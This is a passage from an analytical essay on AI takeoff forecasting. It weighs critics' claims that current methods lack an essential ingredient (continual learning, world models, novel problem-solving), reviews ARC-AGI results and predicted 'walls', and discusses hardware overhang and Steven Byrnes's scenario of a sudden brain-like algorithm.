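Once the theory existed, engineers could calculate how much improvement was left. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of its heat into work, where Th and Tc are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. For steam at 373 kelvin and surroundings at 293, the limit is about 21 percent, and Newcomen's engine converted less than 1 percent. Unlike estimates of r, a comparable theory of intelligence would let us work out how far today's software is from the best possible, and so how long an explosion could last.

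The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before physicists had a satisfactory theory of why wings produce lift. The brothers had an equation for calculating lift, which included a constant derived from Smeaton's work on windmills. Their gliders produced less lift than the equation predicted, so they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and worked out that the accepted constant was about 50 percent too high. Much like scaling laws in AI, their measurements let them predict how a larger machine would perform without fully explaining why.

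Evolution is the most relevant case. It produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, so a theory is not strictly necessary. Blind search may still require too much computation, since Cotra's estimate for evolution, about 10^41 operations, is more than a trillion times what any developer has used to train a model. Evolution may also have been lucky. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it fails almost everywhere else. But AI developers can direct their search, because they choose what to train for, measure the results and start from an enormous record of human thought.

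The atomic bomb is the best example of theory coming first. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and after chemists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, physicists explained the process within weeks. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The true figure for a bare sphere is about fifty kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without first testing one.

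Trial and error could hardly have produced that bomb, because an inadequate version does almost nothing. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each split leads to 0.9 more on average, the reaction dies away, but if each leads to two, 80 generations multiply the number of splitting atoms by about 10^24 in roughly a microsecond. A tinkerer with half the necessary uranium would therefore have seen no sign of being on the right track. Uranium-235 also makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and no government would have paid to separate it without a theory that predicted the result.

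Whether AI must wait for a theory depends on whether researchers can see partial success. A poor steam engine still pumps some water, and a poor glider still flies a short way, so their builders could improve them step by step. The same has been true of AI so far. Small models do a little of what larger ones do well, and the loss falls smoothly as models grow. But some ability that an explosion requires, perhaps the ability to keep learning after training, could show no partial success below a threshold. Supporters of the strict breakthrough scenario would have to show that such a threshold exists and that only a theory could get researchers past it.

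## Arguments that current methods lack an essential ingredient

Many critics of current AI ask for less than a theory of intelligence. They name an ability that AI systems lack and argue that developers will need a new method to supply it. They disagree about which ability it is, but their arguments have the same three premises:

1. AGI needs ability X.
2. Present methods do not supply X.
3. More scale and ordinary engineering will not supply X either.

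The argument has three premises: current systems lack some ability X, general intelligence requires X, and extending current methods won't produce X. People on both sides often accept the first two. In 2018 no AI system could write a coherent essay, and an AGI would have to be able to, but larger networks and more text were enough to fix that. A critic therefore has to defend the third premise by showing that X is different. Even a real gap might not prevent an intelligence explosion, which needs only systems that are good at AI research.

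The argument depends heavily on its third premise, as DeepMind's 2026 report shows. Genewein and colleagues grant the first two premises when they write that most researchers think the present recipe is "insufficient to reach human-level AGI". But they expect much of what is missing to come from evolving the current paradigm, and think researchers would probably try to replace it only once evolving it stopped bringing progress.

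A well-known survey also leaves the third premise unresolved. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

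The survey's phrase could mean training larger models on more text, or it could include reinforcement learning, software tools and any form of memory that developers add next. Someone who expected ordinary research to solve continual learning within two years could answer "very unlikely" and still expect progress to come from current trends rather than a fundamental theory of intelligence. The survey took place when reasoning models were only months old, and most respondents did not work at the companies building the largest systems. A survey like this can't establish which ability is missing or whether AI research depends on it. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

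### Learning from few examples

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of fragments of text, at least a hundred thousand times as much. Yann LeCun made a similar comparison at a talk in Seoul, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

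Part of the gap in language may exist because developers had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it. Since 2023, a contest called BabyLM has limited entrants to 100 million words of training text. In the first year, the best small models beat some models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and basic language understanding. Those tests cover only a small part of what people use language models for.

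LeCun thinks the main cause is the training method. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies what a model learns from pairs of observations. In a good pair, both observations are of the same scene, such as two descriptions of one photograph. The model learns to predict its internal representation of one from its representation of the other, so it has to capture what the two have in common. The paper proves that models trained this way on different kinds of data, such as images and text, arrive at the same representation apart from a rotation. It also shows that ordinary language-model training is a special case with bad pairs, because it uses two parts of one document instead of two views of one scene.

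With good pairs, bringing text and image representations into the same degree of agreement took 42 times fewer training samples. A text model with 109 million parameters agreed with two leading image models better than any language model tested did, including one about 660 times its size.

If a 42-fold saving applied to AI training in general, it would equal about 3.4 years of algorithmic progress at a threefold gain a year. That would be a large advance, though the current trend has produced gains of that size before. But the experiment measured how well two representations agree, and a model can represent objects well without being able to prove a theorem or debug a program. Good pairs are also harder to collect than ordinary text.

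Defenders of current methods reply that the comparison with children is unfair, because a child is born with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a neural network starts from random numbers. They see pretraining as the counterpart of both evolution and childhood, so they think the fair test is how quickly a trained model learns something new.

A recent test, ARC-AGI-3, measures this by recording how many actions a player needs to complete each level of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports that it first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep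 their advantage, and considers GPT-6 Astra to have passed human parity on this measure.

The measure counts only moves, so Astra could reason at great length before each move. The games are also small and have fixed rules. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a network trained on enormous amounts of data must also need enormous amounts of experience to learn each new thing.

In AI research, slow learning matters most where experience is scarce. A laboratory can run thousands of small experiments but only a few of its largest training runs each year, and a researcher has to draw the right lessons from those few.

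### Continuing to learn after training

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of machines that learn continually. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Yet in 2025 he rejected language models as a route to intelligence. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argued that without a goal in the world they have no standard for telling whether an answer was right, and so have nothing to learn from in ordinary use.

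Sutton wants an agent to learn in a continuous loop:

1. It acts, and predicts what will happen next.
2. It observes what actually happens and how much reward it receives.
3. It adjusts its parameters at once, and acts again.

The third step is difficult for neural networks. New training can overwrite what a network already knows (catastrophic forgetting), and a network can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. A team led by Shibhansh Dohare and including Sutton demonstrated this second problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. In one setting, its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a much simpler linear network.

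They also found that the network stays able to learn if the training procedure keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Because this is a modest change to the standard procedure, it supports the view that ordinary research can solve the problem. But the networks in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and keeping a network able to learn does not by itself stop it from forgetting.

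Developers have so far mostly worked around the problem. They train new models every few months on newer data and use reinforcement learning to give models practice at tasks, a limited form of the experience Sutton has in mind. Between training runs, a model can keep notes or retain its earlier reasoning.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that last workaround can do. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. OpenAI's harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra's parameters were frozen in both cases.

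| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) discounts the result because of the difference. The difference does show that Astra and its memory system achieved the 99.9 percent score together. But a developer can build a memory system with ordinary engineering, and if that is enough to make a frozen network learn quickly, it counts against the third premise. The harness also can't explain most of the improvement over earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent on the same test and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

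Learning the rules of a game is much easier than learning a job over several months, so success within a single game doesn't show that a system would still be improving after a thousand tasks. Written notes preserve facts well but are a poor way to store a skill, just as reading about swimming doesn't teach someone to swim. Notes also pile up, and the model has to find the right one when it needs it.

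Even if nobody builds a system that learns as it works, that limitation seems more likely to slow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one. A new model can still learn from its predecessors' research during training. But knowledge passes on this way only when developers train a new model, a delay that a system able to learn as it worked would avoid.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun's main objection to language models is that they lack a world model, an internal model of how the world works that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. He says he can't imagine an intelligent agent that can't foresee the consequences of what it does. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and uses it to try out actions before taking them.

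LeCun thinks machines should learn this mainly by watching. He usually calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta to pursue this approach at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding.

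LeCun's calculation is weaker evidence than it seems. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes carry little new information. Children who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent. They still touch things, move around and learn the effects of their actions through their other senses, so their case supports LeCun's broader point about experience more than it supports his arithmetic.

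His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel spends much of its effort on details that nobody could predict or needs to, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the scene instead. In a robot it works like this:

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a long list of numbers that describes the scene, z.
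2. A predictor takes z and a proposed action, and predicts the description of the next moment.
3. The encoder also turns a picture of the desired result into a description, z_goal.
4. The system imagines the results of many sequences of actions and picks the one whose final description is closest to the goal.

If H is the number of actions in the plan, the system chooses the actions a₁ … a_H that minimise:

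distance = ‖ẑ_H(a₁ … a_H) − z_goal‖₁

Here ẑ_H is the predicted description after the last action, and the vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The robot searches again at every step, so it can correct the plan when something unexpected happens. LeCun's full proposal, which *VJEPA* (2026) summarises, has a stack of several predictors that work over different lengths of time. Such a system could plan a journey before working out each movement of the hand.

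Working with descriptions instead of pixels saves much computation. One JEPA robot needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, whereas a system that generated pixels needed about four minutes under comparable conditions, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). But during training, the encoder can learn to give every image the same description, which makes the predictions perfect but leaves the system useless. *LeWorldModel* (2026) identifies this collapse as one of the central difficulties of the approach, and presents a model of only 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels and plans up to 48 times faster than much larger models.

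The largest test so far comes from LeCun's former laboratory. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased, and models with lower error also planned better. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters and more than 10^22 operations of training could solve tasks that required the robot to move objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by mistake and dropped the object. The models also controlled a real robot arm using a single picture of the goal.

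These tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it down somewhere else, are still far simpler than the planning LeCun has in mind. But RoboJEPA makes his proposal easier to forecast. If JEPAs keep improving predictably with compute, a switch to them would start a new trend. There is plenty of room to scale, since 10^22 operations is about a two-thousandth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. However, the predictability depended on a change in the encoder's design. Zholus and colleagues found that predictors scaled well on top of V-JEPA 2.1 but not on top of the version before it.

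Whether language models lack world models is hard to say, partly because people use the term loosely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reportedly thinks it has come to stand for every shortcoming of current AI. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues carefully tested a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model had learned to produce routes without learning a usable map, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent when the researchers closed only 1 percent of the streets.

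That was a small model trained only on directions, so the result doesn't show that larger models have the same weakness. Models trained on random journeys also recovered the map more accurately than models trained on efficient ones, which suggests that the data was partly at fault. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra built models of new worlds as it went along, writing down in its own compact notation where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves it would need. Those worlds are tiny and completely predictable, unlike a kitchen or a road.

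The first premise of LeCun's objection is its weakest point when the question is about an intelligence explosion rather than AGI. In Seoul he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. A software intelligence explosion consists largely of such work, so it might begin even if no robot could load a dishwasher. Poor physical skills would matter more later, when progress depended on building data centres and chip factories without waiting for people. LeCun could answer that research needs a world model, since a good researcher predicts what an experiment will show before running it. But these predictions concern neural networks and code, and an AI could learn to make them from records of past experiments without learning how physical objects behave.

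### Problems unlike the training data

François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, thinks most AI tests are flawed because they measure skill, and a developer can produce high skill at almost any task by supplying enough examples of it. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that a pretrained network can retrieve and blend the huge number of patterns it stores, but that a truly new problem requires it to put together a new procedure on the spot.

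He designed the ARC tests to check for this. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find the tasks fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private tasks, and that each task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public.

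| Test | What the solver must do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-4o, 2024: 5% | o3, December 2024: 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | o3, 2025: about 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out a game's rules and goal by playing it | GPT-5.5, 2026: 0.43% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9% |

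For five years, results on the first test supported Chollet's view. OpenAI's models took four years to improve from 0 percent (GPT-3) to 5 percent (GPT-4o). But in December 2024, Chollet called the result for o3, one of the first reasoning models, a surprising and important jump, and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (reproduced in Willison, 2024).

Chollet was largely right about scale. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months after o3's result, was a much larger model that did not reason at length. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he pointed out that growth of this kind had barely improved ARC scores. As late as March 2026, models that answered without reasoning at length did badly even on ARC-AGI-1. The missing ingredient was the ability to try out ideas while working on a problem, and Chollet had said that something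 of this kind would be necessary. But the existing laboratories supplied it within a few years by applying reinforcement learning to the same pretrained networks.

AI systems beat the later tests much faster than the first, in about eleven months and about six months. This could mean that AI is getting better at new problems in general. It could also mean that developers now prepare for each ARC test, perhaps by training on similar games. The tasks behind the scores in the last row are not public, but they have passed through companies' servers, and *ARC Prize 2025* warns of some risk of leakage for earlier tasks handled the same way. Without a real gain in ability, neither preparation nor leakage easily explains a rise from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent under the standard conditions.

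When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. A rapid improvement came within months. ARC Prize accepts that Astra made real progress but doesn't call it AGI, because every game in the benchmark has fixed rules and a definite goal, which much of the real world lacks.

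Gary Marcus has a different explanation for why neural networks struggle with new problems. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so when Marcus gave the network odd numbers, it copied the other digits but still put 0 at the end. A person, or a one-line computer program, uses a rule that makes the output the same as the input for any number. Marcus concluded that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as networks that learn from examples, and he calls for hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems that combine them.

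Some recent results support him. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for well under a hundredth of a cent each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the two scored 31.53 percent in the current contest, more than either could alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system from July 2026 in which an existing AI model writes a program that models each game, tests it against what happens and uses it to plan. The system scored 100 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, although its makers could study those games beforehand.

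Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra, an OpenAI product, creates and manipulates symbolic models. With access to a computer, Astra also wrote small programs for particular games, including a maze solver and a tool for predicting the movements of patrols.

Marcus seems to have been right that symbols help. But as far as outsiders can tell, Astra came up with the notation itself while playing, and OpenAI didn't design it. If a trained neural network can invent and use symbols when it needs them, then present methods supply the ingredient that Marcus thought they lacked, without anyone redesigning the system around it. He could reply that a network that only sometimes behaves like a rule-based system will fail at awkward moments. In his comments on Astra, he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he suspects that Astra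 will do best where a computer can check the answer.

That has become his main criticism. In November 2026, he argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models remain unreliable and too expensive to justify the money invested in them. Even if he is right about the finances, high costs could limit how long companies can keep scaling without showing that their methods lack an essential ingredient.

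Marcus also points to a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about ten tasks that AI might perform by the end of 2027. As far as he knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them. One is to turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues note that many of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts from 2026 came with proofs in that form. This task, at least, therefore seems close. Others, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book, have no automatic test and will be harder to judge.

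### The record of predicted walls

Critics have been making claims of this kind for long enough to check some of them.

| Claim | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | GPT-4 answered such questions correctly in 2023 | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | GPT-4 came out a year later, and reasoning models in 2024 | Wrong about a stall, partly right about reliability |
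| LeCun, 2023: errors make long answers from language models hopeless | Reasoning models do better when they write more | Wrong |
| Press reports, November 2024: gains from larger pretraining runs are shrinking | Progress in pretraining was slow for about another year, while reasoning models improved quickly | Right about pretraining in the short run, wrong as a sign that AI was slowing |
| Chollet, 2025: pretraining has plateaued on "true generalization" | Models still needed long reasoning to do well on ARC tests | Mostly right about pretraining alone |
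| ARC Prize, before March 2026: AI will need more actions than people to learn a new game | Astra needed fewer on 96 percent of levels | Wrong |

LeCun's argument about errors is worth spelling out, because it looks like a proof. Suppose that each fragment of text has a probability e of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n fragments is still correct is then:

P = (1 − e)^n

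If each fragment has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37 percent chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 has almost no chance. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, which became false once developers trained models to check their work. Reasoning models can often notice an error, go back and try something else, so writing more gives them more chances to get the answer right.

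The 2024 reports of a plateau are the hardest to judge. Several news organisations reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting disappointing results from larger models, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's own figures later showed almost no improvement in loss for much of this period, before a sharp fall in 2026. Raschka, who had said during 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", takes the figures as confirmation. Both sides have a point, because OpenAI did hit something like a plateau for a while, but it ended without a new theory or a new kind of network.

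The list is a biased sample, because people remember a confident prediction that failed within a year better than a cautious one that held up. The critics were also often responding to enthusiasts whose own predictions failed. Still, critics were sometimes right that a larger network of the same kind would not be enough. Their predictions that AI as a whole would stall were much less accurate, because developers changed something other than network size. A good record on the second premise is therefore weak evidence that critics are right about the third.

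### Which gaps might need a new paradigm

Most of these gaps have at least one candidate remedy that would extend current methods and at least one that would require a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning as an evolution of current methods, but they mention pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible paradigm shift. Sutton's proposal to learn from experience from the start is close to the latter. Genewein and colleagues also treat explicit representations of the world as a paradigm shift, but they consider the reliable emergence of world models inside existing networks part of developing the present approach.

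| Gap | Remedy within the present paradigm | Remedy that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Better use of what a trained model already knows | Training on paired views, as in a JEPA |
| Learning after training | Better memory and frequent retraining | Sutton's agent, which learns only from experience |
| Model of the physical world | Training existing networks on video and robot data | LeCun's full architecture |
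| Unfamiliar problems | Longer reasoning, and programs the model writes for itself | A hybrid with rules built in from the start |

No one has shown that any row of the table requires the approach in its last column. On unfamiliar problems, the approaches in the middle column have done much of what critics said they couldn't, at least where the rules are fixed and the goal is clear. RoboJEPA is evidence that LeCun's approach works on simple physical tasks, but not that the alternatives fail.

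The objection that models don't keep learning after training has held up better. Models whose weights are fixed can learn a game in an afternoon if they have good memory, but nobody has shown that memory alone lets them build up expertise over months as a person does. Models also still need vast amounts of training data, though this matters less if they learn quickly once trained.

The remaining objection most relevant to an intelligence explosion is that current methods don't make AI reliable at open-ended work. The most valuable parts of AI research, such as deciding which idea to test with a month of an entire data centre's computing time, produce few results and no quick score for reinforcement learning to use. Critics haven't shown that better tests and longer training would fail to solve this problem. But current methods depend on frequent feedback that is easy to obtain, so the problem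 could last for years after AI has mastered every task a computer can check.

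## How an explosion would unfold after a breakthrough

While researchers look for a missing ingredient, chips keep getting cheaper. The longer the search takes, the more computing power will be available when it ends, so a later explosion could be faster than an earlier one.

### Why a late start can mean a faster explosion

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford presented this argument at a conference in Munich in October 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a popular forecast that cheap hardware will exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI will probably follow within two more, so that human-level AI should arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program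 it to be intelligent. Shulman and Sandberg worked out what follows if the critics are right.

Sandberg's summary of the talk *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) contrasts two cases. In one, hardware is the bottleneck, so researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. They have little computing power left to run more copies of it, so at first the explosion can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

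If software is the bottleneck, computers become powerful enough to run the new AI years before anyone knows how to build it. When the breakthrough comes, existing machines can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version of it. This spare computing capacity is called a hardware overhang.

For example, suppose computing power per dollar improves 1.5 times a year, and the new method would have run 1,000 human-level AI researchers on a company's computers if someone had discovered it today. The same budget buys more if the discovery comes later:

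| Delay in the discovery | Computing power per dollar | AI researchers for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 7.6x | 7,600 |
| 10 years | 58x | 58,000 |
| 20 years | 3,300x | 3.3 million |

In the simple feedback equation, 58 times as many researchers do the same research in one fifty-eighth of the time. If the first doubling of software efficiency would have taken six months without a delay, it would take about three days after a ten-year delay. The overhang doesn't change the returns to research, r, so if r is below 1, the burst of progress still fades.

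Three days is too optimistic, because some research has to happen in sequence. Sandberg pointed out that human researchers often can't plan the next experiment before seeing the result of the last one, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. Salamon (2011) observed that software has an advantage here, because it can run faster on faster hardware. But much of the improvement in computing per dollar comes from doing more operations in parallel, which helps more with running additional copies than with speeding up a single chain of thought.

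Sandberg's evidence that software was the bottleneck looks weaker today. He pointed out that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in AI. Since he wrote, neural networks of a kind researchers had known for decades have become far more capable, largely because developers could afford to train much bigger ones.

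He also concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth. Robin Hanson's view that AI still needs many small software innovations seems to be a counterexample. If each innovation adds a little ability, people put the available hardware to use as they go, and no large reserve of unused hardware remains when the last one arrives. A dangerous overhang therefore requires a discovery that adds a lot of ability at once, an early version efficient enough to leave most of the world's chips free, and chips that suit the new method.

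### A small group and a simple algorithm

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, predicted that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will find a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. He thinks this algorithm would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most about two years.

Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. About 25,000 genes also have to hold the design of the whole brain along with the rest of the body. Human brains have changed little since people lived on the African savannah, yet people have since invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes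 that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has identified yet.

The genome limits how complicated the algorithm can be, but only loosely. It holds about 750 megabytes of information, and even one percent of that could describe a program much longer than the core code for training a language model. Some readers objected that brains are messier than language models, which makes them an odd example of simplicity. Another reader suggested that the crucial part may lie outside the cortex, in which case AGI could be a language model with some extra components.

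Byrnes thinks language models lack the core because most of their ability comes from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early, but he expects it to stop working near the limits of human knowledge. He contrasts them with deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a sign language with its own grammar although nobody had taught them one. Yet in a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, groups of neural networks that had never seen any human language also began to exchange symbols with consistent meanings. These symbols were far from a full language, but the experiment shows that artificial networks can start to develop communication without examples to copy.

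The overhang depends most on how much computing power the new method would need. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI and run it at human speed, though he expects researchers to use more like ten data-centre chips. He puts the training requirement at a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. One reader estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At those prices, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000 in 2025 and $2,000 in 2030.

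This estimate depends on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and it is about fifty times lower than Cotra's figure for the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, which is about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card and would fill more than a thousand data-centre chips. Nobody knows whether a machine would need one stored number per connection. If it did, a few researchers with a small budget couldn't train it, and the overhang would be much smaller.

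Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, which started with no knowledge of how people play. Reaching the level of a skilled player was the hard part, and going far beyond it took little more than extra training. A brain-like system would also have to learn language and reasoning from its own experience, so anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably stop it earlier, before anyone found it impressive.

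After that, Byrnes sees several easy ways to improve it. Developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, let the copies share what they learn, and give it more curiosity than most people have. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would suddenly make sense. He thinks a training run would take a few weeks, and that in a single run the system might become both clearly relevant to AGI and superintelligent within the same week.

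Little of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied, weighted by its quality / difficulty of further improvement

In a trend scenario, improvement gets harder, but AI increases research effort faster than the difficulty grows. In Byrnes's scenario, improvement becomes much easier after the discovery, so ordinary human effort can produce the jump. AI that is good at AI research would appear partway through and shorten the rest. An intelligence explosion in the usual sense would therefore come late and start from an already very capable system.

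The discovery would probably come from researchers working on small experimental systems and publishing their results openly. Byrnes thinks that, once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a superintelligence. He doesn't expect companies to sell the new AI or use it much themselves before it is superintelligent, so superintelligence would arrive in a world much like today's. A group with a secret lead could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would realistically add only months.

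### Byrnes and the coding agents

By February 2026, coding agents were good enough that an interviewer pressed Byrnes on whether language models were going further than he had expected. He accepted that the agents were impressive, though he had not installed one yet, and said that he had never held a strong view on how far they would get but supposed he was surprised. He has also stopped saying that language models will "plateau". He now says only that they will never match people in certain respects, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming generally intelligent.

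Byrnes attributes the agents' success mainly to the huge amount of code in their training data. He also believes AI companies are spending billions of dollars a year on specialised data and practice tasks. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and never put it online, he would be better at using it than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

He also cited a study suggesting that reinforcement learning adds less than it seems to. Given a thousand attempts at a problem, the model from before this training usually found the answer that the trained version gave on its first attempt. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, because 2^10 is 1,024. Byrnes warned that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the latest methods.

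He thinks the fundamental limit is that language models can't keep adding reliable new knowledge to their parameters and building on it. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years with no new data from outside. People in that position invented mathematics, science and a world economy, but he thinks the models would fail. If they trained on their own conclusions, he expects they would lock in their mistakes and gradually get worse.

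Nobody can run that experiment, and Byrnes's explanation for the coding agents is also hard to test. He grants that almost any new mathematics Olympiad problem is close enough to old ones for a language model to solve it. By that standard, much AI research might also count as similar to the training data. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced later in 2026 are even harder to explain this way, since nobody had written them down before. Byrnes could reply that proving a theorem requires building up much less new knowledge than founding a field. He accepts that language models might be dangerous without overcoming this limit, and says that he works on a different problem.

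### Why nobody would have found it already

Researchers and companies have strong reasons to look for a much better way to build AI, so if one existed, someone would probably have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the hands, and perhaps nuclear chain reactions.

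These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea, but far fewer people were working on suitcases or baseball bats than now work on AI. The chain reaction was different, because physicists lacked some of the necessary facts until shortly before Szilard thought of it. Byrnes argues that if missing physics could delay nuclear energy, an equally basic gap in knowledge could be delaying the next method in AI.

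His better examples come from problems that many capable people had worked on. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from statistics, until Judea Pearl and others produced a fairly simple framework. In 2025 Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. It was proved in November 2026, with AI. The long wait supports his point that even well-known problems can stay unsolved, but AI's role in the proof counts against his prediction that AI will remain a research aid like a search engine and won't find the new method itself.

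Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, that match it without clearly beating it. One reader inferred that most progress comes from scale, whatever the design. Another replied that the alternatives may share a weakness because they all learn in roughly the same way. The alternatives are evidence that small changes to the network don't matter much, but they provide little evidence about a very different learning algorithm.

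### Why early versions might give time to react

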